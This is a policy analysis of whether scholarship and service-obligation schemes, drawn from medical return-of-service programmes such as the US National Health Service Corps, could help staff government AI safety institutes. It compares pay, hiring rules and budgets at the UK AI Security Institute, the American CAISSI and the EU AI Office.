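# Could service-obligation and scholarship schemes staff government AI safety institutes?

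## Why AI institutes lack staff and how service obligations work

A service obligation is a contract to work in a specified kind of job for a set time in return for money. Governments use it mostly in medicine. A student accepts a scholarship, or a newly qualified doctor accepts help with student debt, and in exchange works for some years in a place that has trouble attracting doctors. *Financial incentives for return of service in underserved areas* (Bärnighausen and Bloom, 2009) reviewed 43 studies of such schemes, most of them American, and the oldest scheme began in 1930.

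AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks, have a staffing problem similar to that of rural clinics. The public wants the work done, but the people who can do it earn more elsewhere. A scholarship or debt payment might attract some of them. How many would come depends mainly on what they could earn in industry and how much they value the work for its own sake.

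### What the institutes do and whom they need

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its staff follow the development of AI, measure the risks new models pose to national security and public safety, and work on safeguards and methods of control. In one recent project, they compared the hacking abilities of closed models and open models, whose weights anyone can download. Two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier.

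The American counterpart is CAISSI, a testing centre in the Commerce Department that began as the US AI Safety Institute and was then called CAISI until autumn 2026. It does some of its work through outside partners. One partner, the company Scale AI, built a set of tests called DualChem to help agencies judge the risk of AI models in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Ten countries besides Britain have set up similar bodies, including France and Japan, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026).

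Most of the technical jobs are for research engineers and research scientists. The institute described both roles in a January 2024 recruitment notice on WiredGov, a site for British government announcements. Engineers build the tools and methods for testing and work in every research team. Scientists lead the projects that contribute to the evaluation suite, which measures what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. Some posts also require knowledge of another field, because a tester who knows no biology cannot easily tell whether a model's answer about a pathogen would help an attacker.

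In October 2026 the AI Security Institute was advertising for a senior software engineer on its chemistry and biology team and for researchers on its alignment "red team", which attacks systems to find their failures. It was also inviting interest from cyber specialists. Four of its eight listings were for a director, a team lead or a senior engineer. Scholarships produce graduates some years after the sponsor starts paying, and those graduates would still need experience before they could fill such senior posts.

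Experienced candidates have many other offers. The Civil Service Commission (2026), in *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority*, described the people UK AISI wants to hire as "some of the most heavily recruited individuals in their fields". The institute still has more than 100 technical staff, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with bringing top technical people into government for less than private-sector pay. The US position looks worse. CAISI has lost staff and has no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). LawAI's *Building AI Surge Capacity* argues that most of the relevant expertise is outside the US government, and that keeping hundreds of specialists at competitive salaries would cost too much and probably breach federal pay ceilings. A service obligation addresses the pay problem but not the other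 obstacles to hiring. Even the faster federal hiring routes routinely take three to six months, the highest security clearances can take more than a year and are open only to citizens, and recruits with shares in an AI company may have to sell them.

### Five kinds of contract

Service-obligation schemes differ in when a person signs up (before, during or after training), when the money is paid (during training or during service), and whether the person owes work, cash or both. Bärnighausen and Bloom's companion article, *Designing financial-incentive programmes for return of medical service in underserved areas* (2009), uses these differences to sort the schemes into five types.

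| Type of scheme | When the person commits | When the money arrives | What the person owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service-requiring scholarship | Before training or early in it | During training | Service |
| Loan with a service requirement | Before training or early in it | During training | Service and repayment |
| Loan with a service option | Before training or early in it | During training | Service or repayment |
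| Loan repayment | After qualifying | During service, usually in instalments | Service |
| Direct payment | After qualifying | During service, often at its start | Service |

These contracts put the risk on different people. Under a service-requiring scholarship, a student promises years of work in a job they have never done. If they find a better-paid or more absorbing specialty during training, they must either serve in the less attractive job or take a buyout, which means repaying the money plus any penalty. The sponsor also takes a risk, because it spends the money years before anyone starts work, on students who may fail their exams or refuse the job. It has to guess which skills it will want by then.

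A loan with a service requirement moves nearly all of that risk to the student, who owes both the work and the money. A loan with a service option lets the student avoid service at a known price, so the sponsor is fairly sure of getting its money back but much less sure of getting a doctor. A scholarship with a buyout clause looks similar on paper, but Bärnighausen and Bloom explain that the managers have different aims. Those who run service-option loans are normally content with either outcome, while those who run scholarships want the doctor and therefore charge more for leaving.

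In a loan repayment scheme, the worker first borrows, trains and qualifies, with no promise that the scheme will still exist when they finish. The sponsor then pays off part of the debt after each period of service, often every three or six months. Someone who quits stops receiving payments, so many of these schemes need no buyout clause. Loan repayment was also the most common kind of incentive in *Current Programs and Incentives to Overcome Rural Physician Shortages* (2023), a review of American schemes that covers 70 loan repayment programmes with commitments of one to nine years. Workers without student debt gain nothing from loan repayment.

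Direct payments avoid that limit because the recipient can spend the money on anything. A sponsor that pays at the start of service risks the worker leaving before completing it.

Loan forgiveness falls outside the five types. The state cancels whatever student debt remains after a period in qualifying work, and the worker never promises to stay. Anyone who leaves before the period ends forfeits the benefit but owes no penalty.

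### When signing pays and when leaving pays

A candidate's decision comes down to a short sum. Let B be the award, T the length of the obligation in years, and g the pay gap, meaning the yearly difference between what the person could earn in industry and what the state pays. Let m be the yearly value, in money, that the person puts on the mission and the experience. Signing pays when

B > T × (g − m).

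The right-hand side is the cost of serving, which is the pay forgone each year minus what the work itself is worth to the person doing it, added up over the whole term. This sum leaves out tax and interest and treats g and m as constant, although they seldom are.

Of the four quantities, m is the hardest to observe, and at an AI institute it could be large. The AI Security Institute's careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, promises access to several leading models before release, ample computing power and freedom from product pressure. The early access depends on goodwill, because UK AISI cannot compel companies to share models. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from it until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that access returned after 17 days, but losing it for good would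 have made the job less interesting at the same salary.

Leaving early is a separate decision, because by then the recipient has had the award and B no longer matters. After t years of service, with a buyout price of K, leaving pays when

K < (T − t) × (g − m).

In a hypothetical case, a state offers a medical student a $120,000 scholarship in return for four years of work in a rural clinic. The clinic pays $40,000 a year less than she could earn in the city, but she likes rural work enough to accept $15,000 a year less for it. Serving therefore costs her $25,000 a year, or $100,000 in all, so she accepts the offer and comes out $20,000 ahead.

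During training she becomes interested in cardiology, and her pay gap rises to $140,000. Serving would now cost her $125,000 a year, or $500,000 over the term. If the buyout price is the original $120,000, she pays it immediately. She would pay even if the price were tripled to $360,000. After she has served two years, however, only $250,000 of the net gap remains, so she stays rather than pay $360,000. If the state halves the price at that point, to $180,000, she leaves.

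Charges for leaving real schemes have spanned about that range. In the programmes that Bärnighausen and Bloom reviewed, some participants could leave by repaying half the principal without interest, while others owed triple the loan plus interest.

A lenient sponsor might ask a leaver to repay only the unearned share of the award, which is B ÷ T for each year not served. The person then decides whether to stay by comparing B ÷ T with g − m, the same test they applied when signing. Such a contract therefore keeps only people who would sign up again for the same award. Loan repayment in instalments works the same way, since each year the worker weighs the next instalment against g − m. Only a penalty above the unearned share can keep someone whose outside offers have improved, but a student who foresees better offers has reason not to sign a contract with that penalty.

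This problem was easier in American medicine. Bärnighausen and Bloom cite research by Pathman and colleagues in which US physicians under a service obligation did not earn significantly less than other physicians. With the pay gap g near zero, almost the whole award is profit to the recipient. Bärnighausen and Bloom warn that in countries where private practice pays far more than public clinics, money that only makes up the difference is unlikely to attract anyone, and a salary supplement for participants alone is hard to justify to colleagues who do the same work without one. An institute that competes with AI companies for staff is much closer to the situation in those countries.

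### Four ways a scheme can add staff

Bärnighausen and Bloom set out four mechanisms, each with its own conditions.

The simplest mechanism is redirection, in which the money persuades someone who would have qualified anyway, and would have worked elsewhere, to take the underserved job. This only works if the scheme can pay enough to change that person's mind. For an AI institute, the people redirected would be engineers who find the work attractive but the salary slightly too low.

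A scheme can also train people who would otherwise not have trained at all, but only if some able candidates cannot afford the education and universities have room for them. This is slow for a testing body that needs experienced staff now, and new graduates may have the same industry offers as everyone else.

The contract may instead keep people longer. A doctor who would have worked at a rural clinic for two years without any incentive stays for four because the obligation lasts four. The clinic gains two years of work without recruiting anyone extra. For an institute that loses people just as they become useful, longer stays could matter more than the number who join, but this depends on a buyout price high enough to deter people from leaving early.

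The fourth mechanism affects colleagues who never signed a service agreement. Doctors leave remote posts partly because they are isolated, overworked and short of specialist support, and each extra doctor eases those conditions for the rest. In the sum above, newcomers raise everyone else's m. The same effect seems plausible for AI testing in the United States, where LawAI describes the government's existing pockets of expertise as small and overextended.

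Bärnighausen and Bloom note that participants may also deter other doctors by competing with them for patients. Institute staff compete for posts instead. If an institute has vacancies it cannot fill, a scholar adds to its staff, but if its budget fixes the headcount, the scholar takes a post that somebody else would have had.

### Completion, retention and causal effect

Suppose 100 people sign contracts with a scheme and 80 of them serve. Five years after their obligations end, 40 of the 80 are still in the job. Suppose also that 60 of the 80 would have taken the job without the money. The scheme then has a completion rate of 80%, a retention rate of 50%, and a causal effect on recruitment of 20 people. An official report could give only the first two figures, and readers could not work out the third from them.

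The completion rate is the share of participants due to serve who have served or are serving. Retention means staying on after the obligation ends, but a retention figure needs to specify whether that means in the same post, with the same employer or in the same field. A doctor who moves from one poor rural county to another still practises rural medicine, though the first clinic has lost them. An engineer who leaves an AI institute for a university safety group has changed employer but stayed in the field. In the studies that Bärnighausen and Bloom collected, the time between the end of enrolment and the measurement of retention ranged from zero to 29 years, so they chose not to compare the retention figures.

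A scheme's causal effect is the difference between what participants did and what they would have done without it. Nobody observes what they would have done, so most studies use a group of non-participants for comparison. The two groups can differ because of a selection effect, in which people already inclined to serve are the ones who sign up.

This follows from the signing rule. Suppose a scheme is worth $30,000 for each year of service, and rural jobs pay $40,000 a year less than city jobs. Doctors who value rural work at more than $40,000 a year would work there without an award, so for them it is a windfall. Those who value it at less than $10,000 stay in the city despite the award. The scheme changes the decisions only of those in between, but the windfall group signs just as readily and is the least likely to leave.

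Selection of this kind raises the completion rate, which can be very high even if the scheme changed nobody's decision. It also makes different types of scheme harder to compare. Someone who signs up for loan repayment at thirty, with a job offer, knows the pay gap they face and their own preferences far better than a student does. Bärnighausen and Bloom report that American state schemes that enrolled qualified workers had higher completion rates than those that enrolled students, but part of that advantage may come from enrolling people who had already decided to go.

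Retention rates can make a scheme look better or worse than it is. A scheme that attracts enthusiasts looks more effective because they stay. One that recruits reluctant people can have poor retention despite a large effect on recruitment, because those people have strong reasons to leave when their contracts end. Comparing participants with colleagues who have no obligation can also mislead, because those colleagues generally chose their workplace, while participants often had to accept one from a short list. In all 17 studies that compared participants with non-participants, the researchers counted as participants only people who had served or were serving, which excluded those who took the money and never started work.

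The best evidence on the causal question would come from an experiment. Researchers could randomize the offers, though not who accepts them, for instance by giving different graduating classes or medical schools awards of different sizes. Bärnighausen and Bloom suggest this but doubt that it would be politically or administratively feasible. The next best method is to record how much people want the work before they are offered money, then compare participants with non-participants who wanted it equally. Few researchers had done even that, and all 43 studies in the review were observational.

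## How AI safety institutes hire and pay today

An institute that is short of engineers can raise pay, loosen its hiring rules or borrow people from elsewhere before turning to service obligations. Britain has used these measures extensively. The United States has used them less, and its institute has repeatedly lost its director.

### Britain's pay and hiring exceptions

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) pays its technical staff a base salary plus a "technical allowance", which is part of their regular pay. Together these come to between £65,000 and £145,000 for most offers, according to *Misuse Red Team*, the institute's advertisement (deadline September 2026) for people who attack the safeguards of AI models. The institute also pays 28.97% of the base salary into a pension, and the last column below applies that rate.

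| Level | Total salary | Base | Technical allowance | Employer pension contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | about £11,500 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | about £13,700 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | about £17,900 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | about £21,600 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £74,605 | £70,395 | about £21,600 |

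At level 7, the top level, the allowance makes up almost half the salary. The institute pays no pension contribution on the allowance, which saves it about £20,000 a year per employee at this level. Even so, salary and pension together come to about £167,000. The post is outside the pay framework that the government uses for its other digital and data specialists, on the grounds that it needs deep expertise in frontier AI.

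Hiring speed was also a problem for UK AISI, because civil service appointments normally require fair and open competition, and the people it wanted were used to going from application to first day in about a week. In 2024, the institute took this to the Civil Service Commission, which regulates appointments. Section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act lets the Commission exempt an appointment from open competition if the needs of the service justify it. The Commission tried out "class approvals", which let the institute hire a small number of people for specified types of role if they passed technical and behavioural interviews. The institute reported back on how it used them, and the Commission raised the number of people it could hire this way. Other organisations now use class approvals too.

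Such exceptions are meant to bring in specialists for a fixed period. That suits an engineer who wants a few years in government, but a scheme that required five years of service would need posts that last five years.

Britain's AI Security Institute also recruits from abroad. It can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas, but non-technical staff must meet the ordinary civil service nationality rules. Security vetting further limits who can fill some posts. The two lower levels of clearance usually require at least two years of recent UK residence, and the highest usually requires ten.

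These terms have helped the institute build a technical staff of more than 100, but nobody can say how much each one contributed, because higher pay, faster hiring, open nationality rules and early access to new models all began within a few years of each other.

The institute has lost senior people too. Its careers page lists Geoffrey Irving as its former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as its former research director. The page gives no turnover rate, and an outsider cannot tell how often staff leave or where most of them go. The institute has also gained people from AI companies, with alumni of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among its current staff.

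Britain also has a scholarship for AI students, but it does not supply the institute with staff. In June 2025 the government announced the Spärck AI scholarships, which pay for about 100 students to take master's degrees at nine British universities and arrange placements with AI companies. The announcement did not require scholars to work for the state afterwards, so one who goes straight to an AI company owes nothing. The scheme is too new to show where its graduates end up.

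### Departures at the American institute

CAISSI is far smaller. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* put the centre's full-time staff at 20 to 30, before the centre changed its name in autumn 2026. The think tank, which is close to the Trump administration and wants it to grow, writes that the centre "has more missions than people".

The centre has had trouble keeping a director. The first, Elizabeth Kelly, announced her departure in February 2025, according to Fortune (2025). That month, probationary employees at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the centre's parent agency, expected to be dismissed, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025). In April 2026 the administration hired Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as director and fired him within days, according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*. Chris Fall took over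 and resigned in July, after three months.

A Commerce Department official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that Fall's appointment was always going to be temporary, and the department expected to name a successor within weeks. ABC News reported that the director of NIST was still filling in as of November.

The administration planned to move three other senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information. If the centre still had 20 to 30 employees, those three made up at least a tenth of them. Two former officials told the Associated Press, in the story that ABC News carried, that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre has also stopped publishing its research. Some people think being closer to the president could bring it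 more attention and money, while critics fear that politics will shape its findings.

A student who signs a service obligation in 2026 and graduates in 2029 cannot know who will run the centre by then or whether its scientists will be free to publish. The value of the work itself, m in the signing rule, could fall sharply before the student starts. The job might not exist at all. CyberCorps, an American scholarship for government cybersecurity work, has already left graduates without posts.

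### How much money CAISSI has

Published figures for the centre's budget run from $10 million to $100 million, mostly because they measure different things.

The $10 million a year that ABC News reported matches the 2026 budget, but Congress set it as a ceiling. The explanatory statement that accompanied the spending act directed at least $55 million to NIST's AI research and measurement and "up to $10,000,000" to expanding NIST's AI work through the centre, as quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. According to the Congressional Record (2026), the act gave that statement effect in allocating the funds.

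The America First Policy Institute puts the centre's total funding since its founding in 2024 at $30 million, which would fit roughly $10 million for each of three budget years. It also says the centre has no regular annual appropriation. The two accounts are compatible, because a ceiling within NIST's budget for one year does not guarantee funding for the next.

Larger sums have only been proposed. In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill, H.R. 9363, that would establish the centre in law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Congress would still have to provide the money through a separate appropriation. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the sum "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because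 nobody yet knew the right figure.

The House Appropriations Committee (2026) proposed appropriating up to $15 million for 2027. Part of that would go to a grant programme for the security of AI chips, so the money available for staff would rise by less than $5 million. The proposal would also cut NIST's overall funding by $547 million.

Published figures for Britain's funding cover different periods. ABC News puts CAISSI's allocation at about one-eighth of UK AISI's annual budget, which implies some $80 million a year for UK AISI. The America First Policy Institute's figure of over $330 million for Britain covers several years of committed funding.

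Even the full $10 million is a tight budget for 25 employees. It comes to $400,000 each, which has to cover both salaries and computing, and computing is expensive for a body that runs large models.

### American hiring rules

CAISI recruits under direct-hire authority, which agencies can use for occupations with a severe shortage of candidates. It lets them appoint a qualified applicant without scoring and ranking the others or applying the usual preference for military veterans. The federal personnel office has allowed it for technical AI jobs until 2028. The America First Policy Institute considers it a modest help, because attracting applicants has always been harder than choosing among them.

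CAISI's notice for a technical post on its Frontier Assessment team, which evaluates advanced models, requires at least a year of specialised experience and does not accept education as a substitute. The lower of the two advertised levels requires experience equivalent to grade GS-12 on the main federal scale, well above the grades at which new graduates usually start. Unpaid work counts, so a student who had done serious research might qualify. But a scholarship scheme whose graduates had only degrees would be training people CAISI could not hire for these posts.

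The second feature is job security. Appointments can run for up to four years without a new competition, about the length of many service obligations. But the centre may impose a one-year trial period, after which the job ends unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping the person advances the public interest. A scholar could lose the post through no fault of their own with three years still to serve, so the scholarship contract would have to state whether they must repay the money.

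CAISI's notice for its Agent Security team, which studies attacks on AI agents, has the same conditions. It also describes the experience the centre wants: building software that trains or evaluates AI models, researching deep learning or attacks against it, or finding and fixing security flaws.

Citizenship requirements shrink the pool further. A 1976 executive order normally restricts competitive federal jobs to US citizens and nationals, and direct hire does not lift that restriction. The America First Policy Institute remarks in passing that most employees of AI developers are foreign nationals. If that is even roughly right, the rule excludes a large share of the people who already do this kind of work.

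### Federal pay and student-loan repayment

Most US federal employees outside the top executive ranks are on the General Schedule, which paid at most $195,200 in 2025. UK AISI's top salary of £145,000 is about $189,000 at $1.30 to the pound, so the two governments' salary limits are close. Britain's advantage comes more from its budget, nationality rules and steadier management.

CAISI's technical posts are on a separate NIST pay system that rewards performance, but its levels correspond to General Schedule grades. According to the America First Policy Institute, agencies can also add bonuses of up to 25% of salary a year, or 50% with approval from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), and separate awards of up to $25,000 with the same approval. Total pay still cannot exceed $250,600, so someone earning $195,200 could receive only $55,400 of a 50% bonus worth $97,600. OPM can raise pay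 for certain posts above the cap through "critical position pay", and the think tank wants it to do so for some AI roles.

Federal agencies can also repay an employee's federal student loans, up to $10,000 a year and $60,000 in total, if the employee accepts a service obligation of at least three years. Anyone who leaves voluntarily before it ends has to reimburse the agency. Neither of the two CAISI notices mentions the benefit.

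Loan repayment is small compared with the pay an experienced engineer gives up. If she earns $195,200 at the centre and could get $500,000 at an AI company, the pay gap g is about $305,000 a year. Loan repayment covers $10,000 of that, so she signs only if she values the work at more than $295,000 a year. Someone who values it that much would very likely have come anyway. The penalty wouldn't keep her there either, because after three years she would have received only $30,000 in payments, which the higher salary would make up in about five weeks.

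A recent graduate with a weaker outside offer is easier to recruit this way. If an ordinary software company would pay him $30,000 more than the government, $10,000 a year closes a third of the gap, and a moderate preference for public work might make up for the rest. The power is therefore most useful for junior staff with student debt, but the centre advertises for people with experience.

### The European AI Office

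Unlike UK AISI and CAISSI, the European Commission's AI Office enforces a law, the AI Act, which places duties on companies that develop general-purpose models. The Commission counted more than 125 staff in the office in 2025. They included lawyers, economists and administrators, so fewer than that could test models.

The office hires many of its technology specialists as contract agents in function group IV, the highest of four bands for contract staff. Candidates normally need EU citizenship, a degree and at least a year of professional experience. These contracts can last at most six years. A three- or four-year service obligation would fit within that limit, but an agent who wanted to stay longer would have to win a different kind of post.

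Pay depends on grade and experience, and AI engineers are on the same scale as other specialists in their grade. Basic pay for a new function group IV agent is roughly €4,000 to €6,000 a month. The offer is somewhat better than these figures suggest, because EU staff pay a special EU tax in place of national income tax, and many who move from another country receive a 16% expatriation allowance. Still, even €6,000 a month is only €72,000 a year, close to the bottom of UK AISI's range.

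### What AI companies pay

The America First Policy Institute cites the salary site Levels.fyi, which puts median pay for software engineers at AI companies above $500,000 a year. It also repeats a report that Meta offered one package worth as much as $1.5 billion, but such an extreme offer is no guide to what a test engineer gives up by working for the government.

That median combines salary, bonuses and shares. The gap is narrower on salary alone: Anthropic's 2025 advertisements for research engineers in San Francisco typically started at about $300,000 before equity, roughly $105,000 above the General Schedule limit. With bonuses and shares included, the median engineer earns over $300,000 above that limit. Anyone designing a scheme around advertised salaries could therefore underestimate the pay gap by a factor of three. Both figures are American, so neither measures the gap UK AISI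 faces in London.

Equity also affects when people are willing to move. Employees normally earn their shares over several years and lose the unearned part if they quit. An engineer two years into a four-year grant is in much the same position as a doctor halfway through a service obligation, because leaving would cost either of them much less in two years than it would now. An institute that wants to hire such an engineer may do better to wait for the grant to run out than to match it.

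Recruits to CAISI may have to sell stock they own in AI companies, because federal employees cannot work on matters that affect their own financial interests. Each recruit must file a confidential financial disclosure within 30 days of starting and every year after that. The America First Policy Institute lists having to sell stock among the reasons people from industry hesitate to join. Students have few such shares to sell, which is one argument for recruiting them before a company does.

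### Special pay

A government could pay more, as Britain does through the technical allowance. In the United States, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would let the commerce secretary hire up to 15 experts for the centre outside the normal rules on appointment and pay. Their salaries could reach the vice president's official rate, a little under $300,000.

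Raising 15 people's pay from $195,200 to $290,000 would cost about $1.4 million a year before benefits, or a seventh of the centre's present allocation. It would close about a third of the gap with the median AI engineer's pay and, excluding equity, nearly all of the gap with a starting salary at Anthropic. Fifteen posts would be a large part of a body with 20 to 30 staff, but Obernolte thought the 15-post limit might be too low. He proposed removing it, then withdrew that amendment too because he did not know the right number.

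The bill also offers limited support for long careers because its provisions would expire five years after enactment. A student who began a four-year degree when it passed would have about a year of guaranteed special pay left on graduation.

### Secondments and fixed tours

Secondments bring in people who remain employed by their home organisation. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, an American agency can borrow staff from universities, non-profits and federally funded research centres, and split the cost with them. The law does not cover companies, where most AI specialists work. The Pentagon has a separate exchange programme for the private sector, which the America First Policy Institute wants to extend to AI jobs across government. H.R. 9363 would also let the centre exchange staff with its counterparts in friendly countries.

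Secondees from AI companies can create conflicts of interest for a testing body. They may know better than anyone how their company's models fail, but they will go back to jobs there, or may be testing a competitor's models. University secondees raise fewer such concerns.

The US Tech Force, which the federal personnel office announced in December 2025, offers fixed tours of one or two years instead. Each cohort is to have about 1,000 fellows, who will work in technical jobs at federal agencies under managers from the private sector. Recruitment is centralized, but the agencies pay the salaries. The America First Policy Institute suggests that Congress spend $50 million to cover a third of each salary, which implies average pay of about $150,000 for 1,000 fellows.

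More than 35,000 people expressed interest in the first month. That is a good sign for demand, but filling in a form takes little effort, and the total does not show how many are machine-learning researchers rather than, say, web developers. Hardly any fellows can have finished a two-year tour yet, so nobody knows how many will stay in government. The think tank also asks the personnel office to give CAISSI preferential access to fellows, because the centre competes for them with much larger agencies.

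Unlike a service obligation, a tour appeals to people who want to work in government without a long commitment, and it requires no advance payment that the state might lose. But the agency gets little time from each fellow. The highest security clearances take so long that a fellow on a one-year tour might leave before being allowed to see the most sensitive work.

### Part-time experts and outside testers

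A reserve would take less of each person's time. The America First Policy Institute proposes a "Tech Force Reserve" whose members would keep their private jobs and work for the government for up to 130 days a year, which the law already permits for special government employees. It suggests $100 million for a pilot at the Pentagon. No such reserve exists yet, so there are no results to judge. Conflict-of-interest law would still apply to members, and would keep an AI company's employee from doing much of an institute's work. The European Union has a similar body, the AI Act's scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts, who advise the AI Office without joining its staff.

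CAISI already draws on specialist knowledge from other parts of government. NIST (2026) told its advisory committee in March that the centre chairs a taskforce on national security testing, with members from the departments of Energy, Homeland Security and War, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. This gives CAISI access to chemists, biologists and cyber specialists it could not afford to employ. The arrangement has done less to supply AI engineers, and in the same presentation NIST asked the committee how it could recruit AI researchers faster.

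The centre also relies on outside testers. It gets access to private tests and data through agreements with METR, which measures what AI systems can do, with SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and with the research organisation RAND, among others. Many of these are cooperative research agreements, under which a federal laboratory may contribute staff and equipment but not money, so the partners need other funds. In 2025 the European Commission instead sought to buy outside help, inviting bids for about €9 million of technical assistance with assessing AI risks.

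A more ambitious version would have AI companies pay. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit private auditors, fund them with voluntary fees from developers, and assign them to companies. Auditors could then pay market salaries without changes to the federal pay scale, and developers could not choose a lenient auditor. The government would still need its own technical staff to judge the quality of the auditors' tests, and well-funded auditors would compete for the same engineers.

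## The National Health Service Corps and state schemes in the United States

The National Health Service Corps is the largest scheme of its kind in the United States and the one researchers have studied most. Congress created it in 1970 to bring health workers to places that had too few. It gives doctors, dentists, nurse practitioners, midwives, counsellors and others a scholarship or help with student debt in exchange for at least two years' work at an approved clinic. The clinic employs most of them and pays their salaries, which the Corps' money supplements.

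The clinic must serve a "health professional shortage area", which can be a district, a group of people or a single facility. A district usually qualifies as a primary care shortage area if it has at least 3,500 patients for each doctor, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Health Service Corps* (2025). Each area also gets a score, from 0 to 25 for primary care, with higher scores for worse shortages.

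### The contracts

Scholarships go to US citizens or nationals who are full-time students of medicine or dentistry, or who are training as nurse practitioners, midwives or physician assistants. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), which runs the Corps, sets out the terms in its guidance, *National Health Service Corps Scholarship Program* (2025). The Corps pays tuition and fees, a yearly sum for other study costs and a monthly stipend, for up to four years. Scholars owe a year of full-time service for each year of support, with a minimum of two. The Rural Health Information Hub lists the same two-year minimum and four-year maximum for the 2026 round.

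Doctors must complete a primary care residency before they start to serve, so the wait can be long. The scholars now in training will become available over one to eight years, according to HRSA's *Report to Congress National Health Service Corps, 2024* (2024).

Loan repayment has no such delay. An applicant needs a professional licence, student debt, and a job or an accepted offer at an approved clinic. In 2026 the first contract pays up to $75,000 for two years of full-time work in primary care, or up to $50,000 in mental health or dentistry, according to HRSA's *National Health Service Corps Loan Repayment Program*. The money is free of federal tax. After the first contract, the Corps may pay up to $20,000 for each further year until the debt is gone. Nobody can receive more than they owe, but even someone with only $10,000 of debt must serve the full two years.

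The table shows the full-time terms of each contract and how many people were serving under it in September 2024. "Students to Service" is a loan repayment contract that students sign in their last year of training.

| Contract | When the person commits | Award | Service owed | Serving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scholarship | During training | Tuition, fees, other costs and stipend | 2–4 years | 1,085 |
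| Students to Service | Last year of training | Up to $120,000 | 3 years | 665 |
| Main loan repayment | After qualifying | Up to $75,000 | 2 years | 8,972 |
| Addiction treatment | After qualifying | Up to $75,000 | 3 years | 2,184 |
| Rural addiction treatment | After qualifying | Up to $100,000 | 3 years | 1,806 |
| State loan repayment | After qualifying | Set by each state | At least 2 years | 2,707 |

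Scholars made up only 6% of the total. The Corps prefers people who can start immediately, and in 2023 it made 180 new scholarship awards, compared with 4,173 new federal loan repayment awards.

The scholarships are nonetheless much harder to get. In fiscal year 2024, HRSA made 172 new awards from 3,181 eligible applications, or about 5%. Among new applicants, the law gives priority to those whose characteristics make them likely to stay in a shortage area after their service, which outside reviewers judge from an essay and letters of recommendation. This is a sensible way to ration scarce money, but it means that if scholars later stay in shortage areas, part of the reason may be that reviewers chose people who were already likely to stay.

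Loan repayment selects people differently, because every applicant already works in a shortage area or has found a job in one. More than half of the eligible applications succeeded in 2024. Nobody can tell from the application form which of those clinicians accepted their jobs because they expected the money and which would have been there anyway.

### How clinicians and clinics find each other

Clinicians in the Corps find jobs through its online list of vacancies and virtual job fairs and negotiate their own contracts, rather than simply being assigned to a clinic. Scholarship recipients have fewer clinics to choose from. In the class of 2025, doctors and nurse practitioners in primary care had to find a clinic with a shortage score of at least 19, while midwives needed at least 16 and physician assistants at least 5, according to the Congressional Research Service. A clinic can normally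 take only one scholarship recipient from each profession a year, and HRSA advises students to apply only if they are willing to move anywhere in the country.

People on loan repayment can work in areas with lower scores, but a high score improves their chance of an award. Participants must get approval before changing clinics. Work at an unapproved site does not count, even in a shortage area.

A clinic could also take some of the benefit by offering lower pay to a doctor whose debts the government is about to repay. HRSA "strongly discourages" clinics from treating the payments as income in salary negotiations, but it leaves those negotiations to the clinic and the doctor. If clinics offer less anyway, part of the award subsidises the employer, and the award does less to attract the doctor.

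### The price of default

Neither contract offers a buyout as an ordinary option. Someone who leaves early is in breach, and the law sets the price.

Under the Public Health Service Act, a scholar who fails to begin or complete the service owes three times the unserved share of the award, plus interest. If B is the award, T the obligation in years and t the years already served, the price before interest is

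K = 3 × B × (T − t) ÷ T.

For loan repayment, the person returns the unearned part of the award and pays a further $7,500 for every month not served, or $90,000 a year. Before interest, that gives

K = (T − t) × (B ÷ T + $90,000),

with a minimum of $31,000. HRSA gives the example of a doctor who receives $75,000 and loses her job for cause after 77 days. She owes $67,089 of the award and $165,000 for the 22 months she did not serve, a total of $232,089.

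Both prices fall in proportion to the time left to serve, and so does the gain from leaving, so the time left doesn't affect whether leaving is worthwhile. A scholar gains by leaving if g − m, the pay gap minus the value of the work to that person, is more than 3B ÷ T. The hypothetical medical student in the first section had a $120,000 scholarship and owed four years of service, then became interested in cardiology. For her, g − m was $125,000 a year. The scholarship penalty comes to $90,000 a year, so she would pay it and leave, whether on her first day or after two years.

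The loan repayment penalty, which is $127,500 for each year not served on a full $75,000 award, would be barely enough to keep her. A doctor who signs because serving costs her less than the $37,500 a year on offer would gain by leaving only if that cost more than tripled. In roughly the last three months the $31,000 minimum penalty applies instead, so leaving just before the end is even harder to justify.

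The government also has strong powers to collect the debt. A defaulter has a year to pay, after which HRSA can report the debt as delinquent, send it to a collection agency and refer it to the Justice Department for a lawsuit. The Treasury can take the person's tax refunds. Some states suspend the licences of clinicians who do not settle. Bankruptcy cannot remove the debt until seven years after it falls due. HRSA waives the obligation only if service has become permanently impossible or would cause extreme hardship.

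### How many serve and how many stay

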